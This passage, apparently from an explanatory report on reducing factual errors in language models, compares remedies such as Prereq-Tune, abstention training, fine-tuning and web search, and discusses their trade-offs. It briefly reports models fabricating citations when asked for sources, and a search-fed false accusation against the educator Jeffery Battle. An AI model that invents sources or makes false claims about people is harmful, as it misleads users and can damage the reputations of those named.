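| Prereq-Tune | Measured for both together: over a third fewer false statements in biographies | Same measurement | Argued: discourages guessing |
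| More data or a larger model | Measured in small models: varied wording aids recall | Argued: supplies missing facts | Measured: larger models not reliably better |

Some remedies for one kind of error make another worse. Abstention training reduces guessing about unknown facts, but it makes a model withhold facts it could have given. Fine-tuning on new facts, which is meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, can stop the model from recalling facts it learned earlier. Web search supplies missing information, but it also brings in pages about other people with similar names, which can lead to false accusations like the one against the educator Jeffery Battle.

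Asking for sources to guard against false claims can also backfire. In Naboulsi's experiment, it led models trained beyond the base stage to fabricate citations far more often. The request is safer if a program supplies the references from a database.
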